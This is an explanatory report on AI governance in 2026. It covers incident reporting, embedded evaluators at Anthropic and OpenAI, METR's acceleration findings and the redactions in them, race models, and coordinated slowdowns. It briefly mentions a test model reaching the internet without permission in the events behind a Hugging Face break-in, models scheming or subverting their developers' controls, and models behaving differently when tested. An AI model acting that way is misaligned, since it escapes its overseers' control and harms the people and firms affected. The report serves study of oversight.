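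A comparable system for AI could have helped. If developers had to report every time a model under test reached the internet without permission, the events of late May would have counted as a near miss. Other developers could then have checked their own test environments. Hugging Face could have started searching for exposed credentials and watching for agents using them more than six weeks before the break-in.

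A report on 5 July would have left only six days to warn Hugging Face. A system that published its lessons months later would not have helped, so urgent warnings would need a faster channel. After the break-in, a central office could have compared Hugging Face's list of suspicious accounts with OpenAI's records. It might have found the connection by 17 July and prevented the damage to OpenAI on 19 July.

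A duty to report would not have helped if nobody at OpenAI had recognised the events as worth reporting. On 27 June, the staff on call saw no need even to stop the test. The duty would therefore have to list specific events, such as unauthorised internet access, instead of asking staff to report whatever seems serious to them. Such a list would produce many minor reports, and somebody would have to sort through all the reports quickly enough to notice the important ones.

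Some features of the aviation system would be hard to copy. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so readers could often guess which company a report was about. A detailed report could also teach criminals how to repeat an attack. The office could hold back technical details until the software's maker had fixed the flaw, as JFrog and OpenAI did, and still warn likely targets in general terms.

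### Why firms keep incidents to themselves

A company that reports an incident gives people information they could use to sue it. California's figure of 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's own answers to investigators. Alabama's attorney general has demanded information from OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Sabin. Reports can also put off customers, expose weaknesses in a company's security or reveal what its unreleased models can do.

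The benefits of reporting go mostly to others. In another made-up example, five developers each have one incident a year. Reporting it costs a developer $3 million in legal trouble and lost business, but saves each of the other four $1 million by helping them avoid the same mistake. If all five report, each gains $4 million from the others' reports and ends up $1 million ahead. But any one of them could save $3 million by keeping quiet and still read the others' reports. If all five keep quiet, none of them gains anything.

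Legal protection would make reporting cheaper. If it cut the cost to $500,000, each developer would gain a net $3.5 million if all of them reported, but a developer that kept quiet would still save $500,000. Another option is to let developers read the reports only if they contribute. A developer that kept quiet would then lose more than it saved. But it could falsely claim to have had no incidents. Hugging Face, which was not testing dangerous agents, would also have nothing to contribute and so could not see the warnings. A legal duty to report, with inspections to check for missing reports, would deal with both problems.

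Legal protection shouldn't cover everything. Under rules like aviation's, OpenAI could have reported the events of May and June in confidence and avoided a penalty for unintentional mistakes. The break-in at Hugging Face would have counted as an accident, which OpenAI would have had to report at once and without immunity. The protection also wouldn't cover misleading customers about safety, which is the core of California's case. The public would still learn less about the other incidents than Bonta wants, but the confidential reports would reach the companies that can act on them.

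## Outside evaluators check what developers say about their models

After the break-in at Hugging Face, customers and officials had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what had gone wrong inside its test environment. Most people who depend on an AI model have to rely on its developer in the same way. The developer knows the most about the model, but it also gains from a favourable report, because a worrying one can delay a release, put off customers or attract regulators. Governments, customers and the public can't easily tell whether a favourable report is accurate.

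An outside evaluator could reduce unequal knowledge by seeing what the developer sees and publishing its own conclusions. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. But evaluators can enter only on terms the developer accepts, which may create a conflict of goals.

### Why evaluators want to work on site

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this isn't enough. A model can cause harm while the developer's own staff are using it, long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises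 that it is being tested. Apollo Research adds that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" as part of a call to slow AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Both companies also made commitments on outside evaluation under a White House accord.

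### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and why.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
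|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced 16 November 2026 |
| People and time | Six METR staff; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | An agreed scope for each assessor, in a secure environment on site |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
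| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots expire unless OpenAI agrees to more |

The biggest difference is who chooses the questions. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow up something unexpected, whereas one with an agreed scope may need permission first. Transluce, for example, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If its team found a problem in another department, it might have no right to investigate.

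NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but notes that OpenAI admitted assessors voluntarily and chose credible ones. A narrow scope can still produce useful work. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans to examine two questions it could hardly study from a finished model alone: whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

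Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls meta-transparency. This gives readers some protection against reports that look thorough only because the evaluators weren't allowed to say what they couldn't examine.

Anthropic's terms also vary. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warns that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

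### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has other sources of money and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a dispute with one developer wouldn't force it to close.

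Anthropic pays Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. These ties seem to conflict with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Anthropic concedes that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but says it is paying directly because neither option exists yet.

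OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. Such rules are useful because assessors can have ties to the industry other than fees. Apollo Research, for instance, offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which gives it a commercial interest in the industry it assesses.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the development of new AI. If a developer's models help to build their successors, its AI could advance faster than its safeguards do, or faster than outsiders can follow. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

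METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It also examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records without repeating the measurements.

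Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because a model may get much better at problems with a checkable answer without improving as much at deciding which problem to work on.

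The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would be a reason to doubt the higher figure, while the second would be a reason to take it more seriously.

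METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress on its models. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. METR considers this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on it.

Staff impressions alone would have given a far higher number. In informal polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still wait days for computing power or lead nowhere.

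### What Anthropic redacted

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and tell readers which findings depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to keep its rivals from using confidential details to speed up their own work.

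This reason for the redactions is serious and only partly commercial. If Anthropic has found a faster way to improve models, publishing it would help every rival speed up too, which is the danger METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave both the commercial and the competitive argument, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic decided for itself which facts were too useful to publish, and a company in its position has an interest in hiding embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones.

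The redactions affected some of the conclusions that matter most for policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check whether METR overlooked one, and METR wrote that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

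Redactions had been less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. The November assessment dealt with more sensitive material. It also began two months before Anthropic announced that it would ask METR only for narrow redactions, so METR's next reports will give a better idea of what Anthropic means by "narrow".

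### A true statement that misled

In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors. The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning threshold.

METR could read the private version of Anthropic's report, which was much less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

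"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but METR's own estimates range too widely to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model raised a similar problem, since hospitals could read an accurate figure and still expect too much of the model. In Anthropic's case, though, the private report contained the doubts that the public one left out.

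In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought these models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers could not have reached that conclusion from the public report, and they learned of it almost four months after mid-July.

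On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic therefore didn't concede METR's point about the July models, and the timing doesn't prove that METR's review prompted the statement. Still, the filing gave investors and the public a clearer answer than the August report had.

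### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

METR learned some of what it knew about Anthropic by talking to staff. Evaluators need these conversations to find out which records exist and what the numbers in them mean. The conversations also carry risks for employees, who must decide how much they can say.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported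 being told that the problem was how Korbak had done it.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher with permission to speak to an evaluator can still share something the permission doesn't cover. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, since an evaluator could leak them or have them stolen. But the public hasn't seen the messages and doesn't know exactly which rules the company applied, so it can't tell whether the researchers were careless with secrets or OpenAI punished them for being candid.

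The dismissals may discourage other staff whichever account is correct. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow can protect themselves by telling the evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator may never notice, because it doesn't know what else the employee could have said.

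Clear written permission would help more than general encouragement to be open. OpenAI could list the subjects that staff may discuss with each assessor, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command settle doubtful cases in advance. Its November protocols cover discussions with employees and dispute resolution. A useful test of them will be whether an employee can report an awkward fact to an assessor and keep their job. METR is among the four assessors, so the affair didn't end its relationship with OpenAI.

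### Whether an evaluator can stay independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

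The comparison with accounting is fair, but accountants' rules exist partly because auditors failed without them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's than METR's is, because Accenture has a large business relationship with Anthropic besides the evaluation.

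Better evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that emissions were within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

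The experiment supports Anthropic's view that a pooled fund would be better. But the Gujarat experiment changed more than the funding, and its repeated measurements would be much harder to copy. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but according to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, evaluators have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about audits before anyone has agreed on standards to audit against. Researchers could develop such standards by debating the evidence, but only if the companies publish it.

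METR's record of criticising Anthropic is better than its critics might expect. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still gained wider access in August, and it criticised Anthropic again in November. METR has some protection because expelling it after a critical review would embarrass Anthropic. But Anthropic could more easily refuse a few of METR's requests quietly, and readers would know only if METR told them.

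In both reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. That may well be correct, but an evaluator's dependence on a developer weakens its reassurances more than its criticisms. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious fault and an evaluator finds 16 of them. If it reports them all, it approves 84 models, of which 4 are faulty, or about one in 21. If it keeps quiet about half of them because it fears losing access, it approves 92 models, of which 12 are faulty, or about one in eight. Its critical reports are accurate in both cases. Readers can therefore accept METR's criticisms of Anthropic fairly readily, but have reason to want more evidence before they accept its reassurances.

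### What developers publish on their own

Outsiders would need evaluators less if developers published more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and how people use them. Its 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies, whose average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly added companies, so developers did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

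The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosure is misleading. Anthropic's August report was long and detailed, but an outsider needed the private version to find the misleading phrase in it. Outside evaluators can therefore catch problems that the index does not measure.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it can't share publicly. An evaluator can see some of this material, but if the developer redacts it, readers have to trust the evaluator's interpretation.

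A government office could receive the unredacted version of each evaluation report in confidence. It could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction protects a real secret, without revealing that secret to a rival. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. A standing duty to submit such reports would work better than a subpoena after the fact, because evaluators would know before they started that someone independent of the developer would read everything.

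## Rival developers try to slow down together

An outside evaluator can report how fast one developer is moving but can't slow down the others. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would worry a cautious developer, but slowing down alone might leave that developer behind. In 2026 the heads of several rival companies said publicly that the whole industry should slow down.

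Two theoretical models describe how separate developers can produce a result none of them wants. In one, the developers know the danger but compete with each other. In the other, they don't compete, but one of them makes an honest mistake.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.8.

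The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the careless winner in this example has a 90% chance of causing one. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only adds risk, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

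s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher μ increases safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by dropping its precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
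|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the next by a gap Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't cut their safety in response to a narrow gap.

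However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The model has one race with one winner, and it doesn't include laws or customers. Real developers release new models every few months and can study each other's products, so they are closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust or agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. They see little chance of controlling what teams know.

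### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation without rivalry. Several people or organisations can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each independently estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, with some random error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one of them mistakenly judges that it would do more good than harm.

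One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N developers wrongly judges a dangerous release safe with independent probability p, the chance that at least one releases it is

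1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten developers and an error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 developers it is 64%. The chance is this high even though no developer is selfish or prone to optimism, because the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate tends to be too favourable.

The same arithmetic applies to a plan that any one party can spoil. If a worthwhile slowdown needs all ten developers and each has a 95% chance of correctly supporting it, the chance that they all do is only about 60%.

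### What shared evidence changes

The 40% figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same test results and interpret them the same way, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of a dangerous release falls to 5%.

Sharing helps much more if each developer has gathered its own evidence. When ten equally reliable developers average their estimates, the typical error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten). If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the average wrongly favours release is then about one in ten million. Real developers would do far worse, because they use similar methods and share some blind spots, which averaging can't remove.

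Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information takes time, that the information may itself be dangerous, and that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. They therefore also consider giving the decision to the group, for example by majority vote. Under a much weaker rule, where a developer needs just one of the other nine to agree that its release is safe, the chance of a dangerous release would still fall from 40% to about 9%.

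American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

A developer can also correct for the curse on its own. Before releasing a model, it can ask what it should believe if it is the only one of the ten that thinks the model is safe. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who take their own fallibility into account act more cautiously, so the curse isn't inevitable. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the estimated benefit needed to justify acting is about twice as high in a group of four as in a group of two. This correction works best if the other developers are equally cautious, but a developer may not be able to tell whether they are.

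The two papers' advice about information is compatible because it concerns different facts. In the race, it is dangerous for developers to know how capable a rival is, but with the curse, it helps them to know how dangerous the technology is. Ideally, then, developers would share what they learn about hazards and keep quiet about their progress. In practice, the same fact can be evidence of both a hazard and progress. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed gave the public a reason to worry, but it also gave rivals one to hurry.

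### From an employees' letter to a training delay

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

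The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so each company could now see that senior people at its rivals were worried too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

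On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night with the idea of slowing down together. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had opposed it two days earlier, which is not surprising because Nvidia earns more when developers buy more chips. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea at first, but the White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

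On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
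- The government could block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outrun their safeguards.

Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

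### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low.

A delay of at least 42 days gives the world almost no extra time, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. A complete stop would not necessarily gain much more, because one developer's pause can't gain more time than the length of its lead. If Anthropic were one month ahead of its nearest rival and stopped all work for six weeks, the rival would reach the same capability after a month.

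Waiting periods slow development more because they apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect on superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
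| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain and that the one for the longer wait generously assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

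In September, Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By this standard, 126 days is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair if the only purpose is to gain time, but Anthropic can use the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, which is worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before anyone has to rely on it.

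The delay also doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One day's share price is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen the week before. But if developers can slow down a little without losing investors, part of the pressure to race comes from their own fear of falling behind.

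### Whether the leader should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting Amodei propose the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position benefits if the ranking stays the same. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

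This objection applies to some of Amodei's proposals more than others. Audits and embedded evaluators may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they could protect the leaders. A waiting period mostly restrains whoever has the most capable model and gives the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both of Amodei's positions on federal law and liability.

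Karpf's objection is harder to answer on the question of who decides. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar problem with letting only those able to take an action vote on it. Suppose three developers could release a system and two of them favour releasing it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect do not. A vote among the three would make the decision less arbitrary but would still ignore nearly everyone with something to lose. An agreement among AI companies has the same fault, while a law passed by elected representatives at least gives the people affected some say.

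Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top". When recruits join because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Safety therefore helps a company compete for staff, which the race model leaves out. But Amodei concedes the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so copying them would not make up for a faster race.

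### Competitors in China

Anthropic's leaders reject a general pause partly because they don't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies alone slowed down, a delay of 126 days would erase between a third and two-thirds of that lead. They might lose less, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and so could slow down too.

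Amodei replies that the United States can take reasonable precautions and protect its lead in other ways, such as by limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Lifland thinks this lead is far too short, because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. The AI Futures Project therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, it would want American developers to continue as slowly as they could without losing.

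The two positions depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. If one extra year is enough, American companies could slow down without an agreement and might still be ahead. If it takes ten years, no lead that either side has described would last long enough, so an agreement would be necessary. Nobody can yet measure how much time is needed, so export controls and negotiations are both worth pursuing. But the two may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

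### When a slowdown is an illegal agreement

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to make their products worse or more expensive. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. They claim that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also allege that this reduced the value of customers' subscriptions.

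The complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had begun cooperating with Google DeepMind and Anthropic some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They also cite the employees' letter, according to a post about the case by Vanderpool.

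The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an illegal agreement. Several companies can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything, and discussing how to prevent an accident is different from agreeing to delay a product. But whether or not the plaintiffs win, their case may lead a cautious company lawyer to advise against sharing even the evidence about hazards that would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

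*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption could let the companies divide up the market and call it a safety measure. If Congress sets the pace, the companies may not need an exemption, because they would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Anthropic's own training delay is also easier to defend, because a company that slows down by itself has made no agreement with its rivals.

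### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Even a lawful agreement would fail if developers could secretly break it. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) analyses the AI race as one in which each party gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. If the parties face this choice repeatedly, the threat that the others will also start racing can keep each of them to the agreement. Whether the threat works depends on how much they care about the future and how soon they notice cheating.

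For example, suppose that two developers each earn 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that secretly races while the other holds back earns 5 a month until somebody notices, after which both race for good. Let w be how much a developer values next month's earnings compared with this month's. If it takes k months to notice, honesty pays when

3 ≥ 5(1 − wᵏ) + wᵏ,

which simplifies to wᵏ ≥ 0.5. If the other developer notices after one month, next month's earnings need to matter only half as much as this month's. If it takes six months, they must matter at least 89% as much. A developer that expects to win the race within a year may not care enough about later months to stay honest.

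Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, because they could discover a broken promise within days. Outsiders can't see whether Anthropic uses a new model for research on the thirteenth day, but METR's staff inside the company might. Lifland would instead limit the computing power that developers use for AI research. This would avoid some of the argument about whether a particular model is safe enough, but somebody would still have to check what the computers are doing.

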